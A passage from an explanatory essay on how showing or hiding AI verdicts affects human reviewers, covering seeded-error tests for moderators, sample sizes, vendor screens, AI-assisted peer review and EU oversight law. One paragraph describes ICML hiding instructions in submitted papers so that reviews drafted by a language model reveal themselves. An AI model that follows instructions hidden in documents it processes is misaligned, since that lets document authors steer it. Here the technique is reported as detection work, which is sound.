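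The third rate comes from software developers. Claude Code, the coding agent from the causal-inference experiment, can ask for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high rate doesn't necessarily mean that users are careless. If one in 1,000 commands were dangerous, users who caught every dangerous one would have an approval rate only 0.1 percentage points lower than users who caught none, so the approval rate would be almost useless for estimating how many dangerous commands users catch.

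Users treat other requests differently, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. They may read plans more closely, or they may find more to disagree with, since a developer can reject a good plan because they prefer another. The 97% also excludes commands that users have stopped checking. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the program not to ask again about shell commands.

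Anthropic also measured the catch rate directly in an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers to work in a special coding environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%.

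Unlike the 97%, this figure shows that people missed most of the errors they were shown. But Anthropic published it to argue for replacing the prompts with its own automated check, so it had an interest in a low number. The testers were not protecting their own code, which may have made them less careful, although knowing that they were being evaluated could have made them more careful. Anthropic also does not report how often they rejected safe commands, and a tester who refused 13.6% of all prompts at random would have achieved the same catch rate.

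The testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They may have become less attentive, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing at random, and people who reached 50 prompts may have been faster or less careful from the start.

### Setting up a test

A platform can run a similar experiment on its own moderators. Its main tool is the seeded case, a case with a known answer that the team places in the queue to test reviewers. To compare visible labels with hidden ones, for example, a team could take these steps:

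1. The team writes down its main measure, the smallest improvement it cares about, and how many new errors it would accept in return.
2. Software assigns each moderator at random to visible or hidden labels.
3. The team adds seeded posts to every queue, some with wrong verdicts and some with correct ones.
4. A separate panel settles the right answers from the post and thread, without seeing the classifier's label or any moderator's decision.
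5. The software records every answer, the time from opening the post to submitting the answer, and whether the moderator opened the thread.
6. After a few weeks, the two groups swap displays, and the team checks whether the first display affected how moderators worked with the second.

Assigning moderators at random is more reliable than asking for volunteers, because moderators who offer to work without labels may already be the more independent ones. The team could instead randomise posts, so that each moderator sees labels on some posts and not others. This needs fewer moderators, but they might infer something from a missing label, as the clinicians seem to have done when the AI deferred.

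The seeded posts have to include correct verdicts, or a moderator who reversed everything would look perfect. They also shouldn't noticeably change the share of wrong labels in the queue. If a moderator gets 1,000 ordinary posts, 100 of them with wrong labels, adding 20 wrong and 20 correct seeded verdicts raises that share only from 10% to 11.5%. Each seeded post should carry the label the classifier actually gave it, and the platform must ensure that decisions on seeded posts don't remove anything from the live site.

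If the panel could see the labels, anchoring could lead its members to accept some of the classifier's mistakes as correct. They would then mark moderators right for accepting the same mistakes, which would bias the comparison in favour of visible labels. Three panel members can settle most posts by majority vote, but the team should report two-to-one votes separately, because a moderator who sides with the minority hasn't clearly made a mistake.

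In the tissue experiments, people kept making the AI's mistakes after the researchers had switched it off, so moderators who start with visible labels may keep judging the way the classifier does once the labels are hidden. The team can check for this carry-over by comparing how the two groups perform with hidden labels. If the group that saw labels first does worse, the team should use only the data from before the swap. This comparison can easily miss a moderate carry-over effect, so it is safer to collect enough data in the first period to answer the question without the second.

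Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 had people answer before they saw the AI's advice, as in independent-first review. Only four, including some that used both orders, showed the advice from the start. Most of these studies therefore can't show how a label affects a moderator who sees the AI's verdict immediately.

Twenty of the studies also used novices. Their interventions, such as explanations, helped people separate good advice from bad in seven studies, made them worse at it in five and had no clear effect in six. A team should therefore use a two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as benefit.

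### How many seeded errors the test needs

Suppose moderators catch 40% of wrong verdicts with visible labels, and the team wants to know whether hiding them raises this to 55%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm if the display makes no difference, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real, which statisticians call 80% power. With *p₁* and *p₂* for the two catch rates and *p̄* for their average, the number of seeded errors needed for each display is:

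n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. With catch rates of 0.40 and 0.55, the formula gives about 173 seeded errors per display.

That number would be enough if every seeded error went to a different moderator. In practice each moderator sees several, and some people are better at catching errors than others, so 20 answers from one person contain less information than 20 answers from 20 people. The team can correct for this by multiplying by:

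1 + (seeded errors per moderator − 1) × correlation

The correlation measures how similar one moderator's results are to each other. If it is 0.05 and each moderator sees 20 seeded errors, the multiplier is 1.95, which raises the requirement to about 337 per display.

| Seeded errors per moderator | Seeded errors per display | Moderators per display |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 207 | 42 |
| 10 | about 251 | 26 |
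| 20 | about 337 | 17 |
| 40 | about 510 | 13 |

Each seeded error added per moderator increases power by less than the one before. If the correlation is 0.05, a test with fewer than nine moderators per display can't reach 80% power, however many errors each moderator sees. That correlation is also an assumption. If it were 0.10, a test with 20 errors per moderator would need 26 moderators per display instead of 17, so a team should estimate the correlation in a pilot before deciding the size of the test.

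The test adds only about 18 hours of reviewing. Each of the 34 moderators reviews 40 seeded posts, half of them with wrong labels, which makes 1,360 reviews at the earlier speeds of 40 seconds with a label and 55 without. Detecting a smaller effect takes far more reviews. To find a rise from 40% to 45%, the team would need about 1,530 seeded errors per display before the correction, and about 150 moderators per display after it.

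A test of this size may still miss harm from hidden labels. If 100 verdicts in 1,000 are wrong, a 15-point rise in the catch rate fixes 15 errors. But the other 900 verdicts are correct, so a 1.7-point rise in the false overturn rate creates 15 new errors and cancels the gain. Detecting a rise from 2% to 3.7% requires about 1,500 correct verdicts per display, even before correcting for correlation. The seeded posts supply only 340.

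The team can get the rest from the ordinary queue. When a moderator's answer differs from the classifier's label, one of them is wrong, and the panel can judge a random sample of these disagreements to decide which. The team would then have thousands of correct verdicts per display, and differences between moderators would limit precision more than the number of posts does. Comparing each moderator's false overturn rate with their own rate before the test removes some of that variation.

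The results also give the team the gain and loss for the break-even formula, measured on its own moderators rather than taken from research that used wildlife pictures.

### How such a test can mislead

Moderators may recognise a seeded post because it discusses last season's cup final, comes from a deleted account or has already been mentioned by a colleague. Moderators who suspect a test will slow down and open the thread, so the catch rate will look better than it is on ordinary posts. The team can check for this by comparing review times on seeded and ordinary posts of similar length, or by asking a few moderators outside the test to pick out the seeded ones. If those moderators do better than chance, the team needs to make the seeded posts look more like ordinary ones.

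Novelty may also explain the early results. Moderators who lose their labels are likely to be more careful for a while, partly because the screen has changed and they know someone is interested in the result. The effect in the first week may not last, just as people stop noticing warnings. A team that spreads its seeded posts evenly over two months can compare the first fortnight with the last, though it needs more seeded posts to detect a difference.

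The seeded errors may also differ from the errors that the classifier makes in practice. Successful appeals are the easiest source of known mistakes, but people appeal when a platform removes their posts, so appeals leave out threats that the classifier wrongly cleared. Appeals also favour mistakes that are obvious once someone points them out. Moderators will catch more of those under any display, and the test will miss the subtle errors, on which the label may have the most influence. The panel should instead judge a random sample of past posts and use the errors it finds, although at an error rate of 10% it has to read about ten posts to find each one.

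The number of different posts also matters. If all 34 moderators see the same 20 errors, the team will learn only how hiding the labels affects decisions on those 20 posts, and a few unusual posts could determine the result. The team could instead find 200 errors and give each moderator a random 20 of them, using the same pool for both displays. To find 200 errors, the panel would have to read about 2,000 past posts, which is likely to take longer than everything else in the test.

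## What do organisations and regulators do now?

Teams that buy review software get a display the vendor has already chosen. Vendors' manuals describe these displays in some detail, and products that do similar jobs differ in what they show.

### Screens that vendors sell

Khoros sells software to companies that run online communities. Its *AI Moderation* describes a queue in which every pending post has a title, an author, a date and an "AI Verdict" such as "Spam (90%)" or "Acceptable (60%)". An icon beside the verdict opens the AI's reasoning. This is full display, and it is roughly the reverse of an evidence-only display because moderators see the conclusion immediately but must click to see the reasons. On the football post, a hurried moderator would read "harassment, 91%" but might never open the explanation, which could have revealed that the classifier had assessed only the words of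 the threat.

The verdict, confidence and reasoning appear again when a user appeals. Khoros advises moderators to consider rejecting an appeal if the AI's confidence is above 85%, its reasoning is clear and the user's explanation doesn't address the violation. The captain could still win, because "he's my friend, look at his reply" does address it. But a score is less reliable after an appeal than before one. Suppose a platform has removed 100 posts that scored 91%, and nine of the removals were mistakes. If six of the nine wronged users appeal and 14 of the other 91 do, six of the 20 appeals are justified, or 30%. A moderator who reads "91%" beside each appeal may assume that only about 9% are justified.

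In Alibaba Cloud's product, an item's presence in the queue shows moderators that the system flagged it. According to *Review machine-assisted moderation results*, the audit page by default lists only items that the system marked "review" or "block", and customers have to change a setting to see the items it passed. With the default setting, moderators can correct false alarms but never see the threats that the classifier missed. Hiding the labels would also achieve less here than in the Khoros queue, which mixes posts that the AI classified as acceptable and unacceptable.

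The buttons also affect decisions. A moderator can pass an item with one click, but must choose a category, such as "Ad" or "Terrorism", to block it. Beck and colleagues found that people avoid the answer that takes more work, so this design probably makes undecided moderators more likely to pass an item. That may suit a platform that worries most about wrongful removals. Moderators can also select many items and pass or block them at once, which makes it easy to decide on a post without opening it.

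In a third arrangement, a moderator who knows whether a comment is already live can tell what the AI decided, even without a label. At OpenWeb, which runs comment sections for publishers including AOL, the AI either publishes a comment and sends it to a professional moderator for checking, or holds it until a moderator approves it.

*Hybrid Moderation in Practice* (Barnoy, 2026) compared the decisions of an AI and human moderators on ten uncivil comments from AOL. They disagreed on four, and in three of those the moderator blocked a comment that the AI had published. OpenWeb and the research team picked the ten comments as typical examples of different violations, so the result isn't an overturn rate for the site. The disagreements also don't show who was right. In a survey of 863 registered users, a majority sided with the AI on all three blocked comments, although the users judged them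 without seeing the thread.

These examples come from companies that sell moderation to others. A social network that builds its own review software has no customers who need a manual, so these screens are a poor guide to what moderators at the largest platforms see.

### Reviewers whose answers train the system

Many reviewers are also labelling data, whatever their job title. When a moderator marks an image in Alibaba Cloud's console, the system changes its result for that image and similar ones, and adds the image to a sample library that it uses from then on. Text also goes into a library.

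A reviewer's independent judgment is more valuable when the system applies each decision to similar content. Suppose the classifier wrongly marks a photograph of a football crowd as "block", and the moderator agrees because the label looked plausible. The system will then block similar photographs that no moderator ever sees. If the moderator had reversed the label, the system would have applied the correction to those photographs too.

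AI laboratories have a similar problem when they pay people to rate a model's answers, the setting Jain and colleagues had in mind when they tested evidence-only displays on raters. If the raters' scores lean towards the AI's own assessment, the laboratory will train or test its next model partly on the current model's assessments. A laboratory can have a second person rate a sample of the same items without seeing the AI's assessment or the first rating. The difference between the two sets of ratings gives an estimate of how far the AI has influenced the first raters, and one blind rating per sampled item costs far less than removing the AI's help from everyone.

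### AI reviews without a score

Academic conferences have to publish the rules for their reviewers, so their choices are easier to examine. At the large conference run by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), researchers review each other's papers, and committee members then decide which to accept. For its 2026 conference, AAAI added one AI-written review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that these reviews cost less than a dollar each.

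The AI review listed a paper's strengths and weaknesses but contained no score and no recommendation to accept or reject. In AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025), the organisers called it a factual review and left subjective judgments to people. The AAAI instructions to reviewers also set out who could read it and when:

| Who | When the AI review became visible | What they had done by then |
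|---|---|---|
| Senior committee members and area chairs | As soon as it was ready | Nothing, or read the human reviews |
| Reviewers of papers rejected in the first round | With the decision | Submitted their own reviews |
| Reviewers of papers that went further | When authors could respond to the reviews | Submitted their own reviews |
| Authors | At the same time as the reviewers | Submitted the paper |

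The pilot therefore combined two designs. Reviewers followed an independent-first process in which they committed to a review and a rating before they could read the AI review. If the paper was still under consideration, they could then revise both. The senior members who decided which papers advanced to the second round had something closer to an evidence-only display. They read two human reviews with ratings and an AI review without a rating, so the AI couldn't shift a paper's average score.

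Even when the score is left out, a reader who finds two strengths and eleven weaknesses can guess the recommendation, and the guess may be unfair to the paper. In a survey of authors and committee members, respondents rated the AI reviews as more likely than human ones to overemphasise minor issues, but also as better at finding technical errors. When the researchers planted errors in published papers, the system pointed out 64% of them, so a paper it doesn't criticise may still contain errors.

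Of the committee members who answered, 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, and 55.6% said it hadn't. The design may have kept the AI review from influencing their judgment, or they may have learned little from it. The second explanation is less plausible, because 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised concerns a human reviewer would have struggled to find.

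The survey's timing also kept the figure low. Reviewers received the questions with the AI review. For rejected papers, this was after the decision, and for the rest, it was before the discussion in which they might have changed their minds. The causal-inference analysts demonstrated that people are poor judges of such influence in any case. Since no group saw an AI review with a score, the pilot can't show how omitting the score affected the results.

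ACL Rolling Review, which organises reviewing for conferences on language technology, goes further in having reviewers work before the AI does. According to *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle*, reviewers who want help paste in the weaknesses they have already written, and the tool comments on the draft but doesn't suggest scores. A moderation version would comment on the moderator's reason ("you haven't mentioned the reply") without offering a label. It couldn't anchor the moderator's first answer, though a pointed comment could still reveal the AI's verdict.

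### Giving the AI's report to one reviewer of two

Most of these designs treat every reviewer of a case alike. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, a paper from August 2026, argues for treating them differently. Two reviewers who read the same AI assessment can copy each other's mistakes and share the same blind spots. If only one of them reads it, the pair still gets the AI's help, and the other reviewer investigates without it.

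On a moderation team, one moderator would see the AI's verdict on the football post, "harassment, 91%", and the other would see only the post and thread. The platform would gain most from this arrangement where it already pays for two opinions, since adding a second reviewer for every post could double the cost.

The paper also identifies a weakness in independent-first review. Withholding the AI report until reviewers have submitted their answers keeps its verdict from influencing them, but knowing in advance which issues it will check can still change what they investigate. An AAAI reviewer who knows that software will test the equations might skip them and spend the time on the paper's originality. That may be a sensible division of labour, but if the software misses an error in the equations, no person will have checked them. A moderator who knows that a classifier checks for threats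 might similarly read only for spam.

### When reviewers can get a verdict elsewhere

An organisation that hides its own AI's output can't be sure that reviewers work without AI. In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied reviewers' use of AI at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which received more than 24,000 papers in 2026. One of the conference's two policies banned reviewers from any use of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other let reviewers use them to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review. The researchers assigned the policy at random for a subset of papers and reviewers.

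The permissive policy resembles an evidence-only display because reviewers could get help with the material but were supposed to reach their own conclusions. It made almost no difference to the outcome. Papers scored 3.31 on average under one policy and 3.32 under the other, and the acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%. Reviews under the permissive policy were slightly longer and received slightly higher ratings from the committee members who oversaw them.

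In an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model. Under the permissive policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly ruled out. The first figure may be too low, because people tend to under-report breaking rules and the reviewers could choose whether to answer. An AI-text detector classed only 52.2% of the reviews written under the ban as human-written. But Kim and colleagues cite research in which such detectors often classed human-written reviews as AI-written when AI had only polished them.

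Rule-breaking doesn't fully explain why the two policies led to the same scores, because reported use still differed widely between them (22.5% and 91.5%). A more likely reason is that most reviewers used the models for tasks other than reaching a verdict. Polishing text was the most common use (73.8%), followed by understanding the paper (66.5%). The experiment is reassuring about that kind of help, but it provides little evidence about what happens when reviewers read an AI's opinion of the paper before forming their own.

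The main lesson for moderation teams is that moderators may find a substitute for a hidden label. A moderator who wants the classifier's verdict could instead paste a post into a chatbot and ask whether it is harassment. The answer might be no better than the label, and the platform would have no record of it. A test that compares visible with hidden labels would then underestimate the effect of hiding them. Software that blocks copying would make this harder, and giving moderators enough time would reduce their need for a shortcut.

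ICML instead enforced its rule by hiding instructions in papers. If someone fed a paper to a language model, the instructions would leave traces in the review. The organisers caught several hundred reviews this way, then rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. Few employers have a comparable penalty available, or would want to use it over a single pasted post.

The Neural Information Processing Systems conference (NeurIPS) has designed a trial that avoids some of these problems. It assigns volunteers at random, paper by paper, to review alone, to use a language model freely or to use it with structured guidance. The model is inside the reviewing software, which logs every exchange, so the organisers should be able to see what reviewers ask for, not just whether they used the tool. The committee members who assess the reviews don't know which group each review came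 from. Some of those assigned to review alone may still open a chatbot in another window.

### A score that investigators can't see

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, shows an AI risk score to some child-welfare staff and hides it from others. Since August 2016, its child-welfare office has used a tool that draws on more than 100 facts from county records to score the risk to each child in a report of suspected neglect or abuse, on a scale from 1 to 20. Call screeners, who take the calls, and the supervisors who decide whether to open an investigation see the highest score among the children involved. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied these screeners.

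Investigators, who visit the family and help decide what happens next, can't see the Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score, and neither can the courts, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). The county was then considering whether to change this rule. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) had earlier reported that the score was hidden from investigators to avoid biasing them. The department's current description, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, says the tool still supports call screeners and supervisors, but doesn't restate who else may see the score.

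Investigators could try to infer the score from the fact that they have a case at all. They wouldn't learn much. Under the first version of the tool, these were the shares of reports that supervisors sent for investigation:

| Score category | Sent for investigation |
|---|---|
| "Mandatory" | 61% |
| High | 47% |
| Medium | 42% |
| Low | 31% |
| No score | 23% |

Supervisors could override even a "mandatory" score, and did so in 39% of cases. Partly because of these overrides, cases in the top category were only about twice as likely as those in the low category to lead to an investigation (61/31), so receiving a case gives an investigator only weak evidence about its score. In a moderation queue that contains only flagged posts, by contrast, reviewers can tell that every post was flagged.

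The rule also gave the county a fairer way to evaluate the tool. After the county introduced the tool, a larger share of the children whose cases were investigated turned out to need further help, meaning that investigators opened a case or someone reported the child again within 60 days. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) notes that if investigators had seen the scores, they might have opened more cases simply because the scores were high. It concludes that the increase reflects a real change in which families the county investigated. Seeded cases wouldn't have worked here, because investigators can't visit a fictional family.

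That evaluation compared about 31,000 children from before the tool was introduced with 34,000 from afterwards, so other changes over the same period could have contributed to the results. A later one, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2023), found that investigations led to fewer removals of children from their homes and that differences between Black and White children had narrowed. It attributes these results to the tool combined with changes in policy and practice, and can't separate their effects. Neither evaluation compared investigators who saw the score with investigators who didn't, so the access rule remains untested.

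### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply a "high-risk" AI system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse that output. The design must also enable them to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on the system, which the Act calls automation bias.

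These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, summarised in A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The National Law Review lists employment, credit assessment and law enforcement among the stand-alone uses, and medical devices among the products. A system that recommends job applicants would have to comply about eight months before one that marks tumours on a scan.

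Content moderation isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to the screen where a moderator reviews the football post. A platform could still use Article 14 as a checklist.

Article 14 doesn't require anyone to hide a verdict. Its closest rule covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. "Separately" suggests that the second person shouldn't just countersign the first person's answer, but both can see the system's match and be swayed by it.

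It is less clear whether a warning alone would be enough. The line "AI can be wrong, check the context" meets a narrow reading of the duty, which is to make people aware. But awareness is a weak safeguard, since Vicente and Matute's students followed the AI's mistakes even when they knew roughly how often it was wrong. A supplier who relied on a standing disclaimer would also have done nothing about the other items on the list, because the disclaimer doesn't explain what the system gets wrong or help anyone interpret a score of 91%.

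There is a much stronger case that a known-bias warning meets the law's requirements, because it also covers the system's limits and helps the overseer interpret the score. But the law doesn't set a minimum catch rate for warnings, so a supplier could meet the wording with a display that barely changes anyone's decisions.

Removing the verdict completely raises the opposite difficulty, because a person who never sees the output can't interpret, disregard or reverse it. If that person is the only overseer, an organisation that hides every verdict may find it harder to demonstrate compliance than one that shows them all. Independent-first review avoids this problem because the overseer eventually sees the verdict and can reject it. An arrangement like Allegheny's also avoids it, because someone other than the investigator sees the score and has the authority to override it.

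### Records of a verdict that the reviewer never saw

A verdict hidden from the reviewer can still affect the decision by determining which cases get reviewed. A moderator looked at the football post only because the classifier's 91% put it in the queue. If the moderator removes the post, the captain has a fair claim to know that software picked it out, even though the moderator can truthfully say that no AI influenced the judgment.

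Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post has to give the user its reasons, including whether it found the post by automated means. The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI's role in certain significant decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and requires organisations that use those systems to keep their logs for at least six months. These duties apply whether or not the reviewer saw the AI's verdict. If a platform hides the classifier's verdict from its moderators, they can't explain it to the user, so the software has to add that part of the explanation.

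The platform therefore needs to store the verdict, the version of the classifier that produced it, and whether and when the moderator saw it. Alibaba Cloud's console keeps results for up to seven days. If the captain appealed after two weeks, a platform that hadn't saved its own copy couldn't tell him what the classifier had decided.

AAAI's pilot shows that an organisation can temporarily hide an AI's output from reviewers and still disclose it to the people it affects. Authors received the full AI review, labelled as AI-generated, and those whose papers reached the second round could respond to it as they would to a human review. Allegheny is more guarded. It keeps its scores for evaluation and documents overrides, but limits access, partly to avoid stigmatising families.

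If the platform tells the captain the AI's score, he may quote it in his appeal ("your AI was only 91% sure"), which would reveal it to the moderator who handles the appeal. The platform could ask that moderator to judge the post and thread before reading the appeal, but the appeal may contain context that the thread lacks.

A harder objection is that the organisation knew something its reviewer didn't. Suppose an Allegheny investigator visits a family, finds nothing alarming and closes the case, and the child later comes to serious harm. If the family's score was 20, people will ask why the county hid it from the investigator. Avoiding bias is a reasonable justification across thousands of cases but will sound weak in that one. The county could reduce this risk by having the software compare the score with the investigator's conclusion once it is recorded, and send the sharpest conflicts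 to a supervisor who can see both. The investigator would still work without the score, but a high score would no longer go unnoticed when a case closed.
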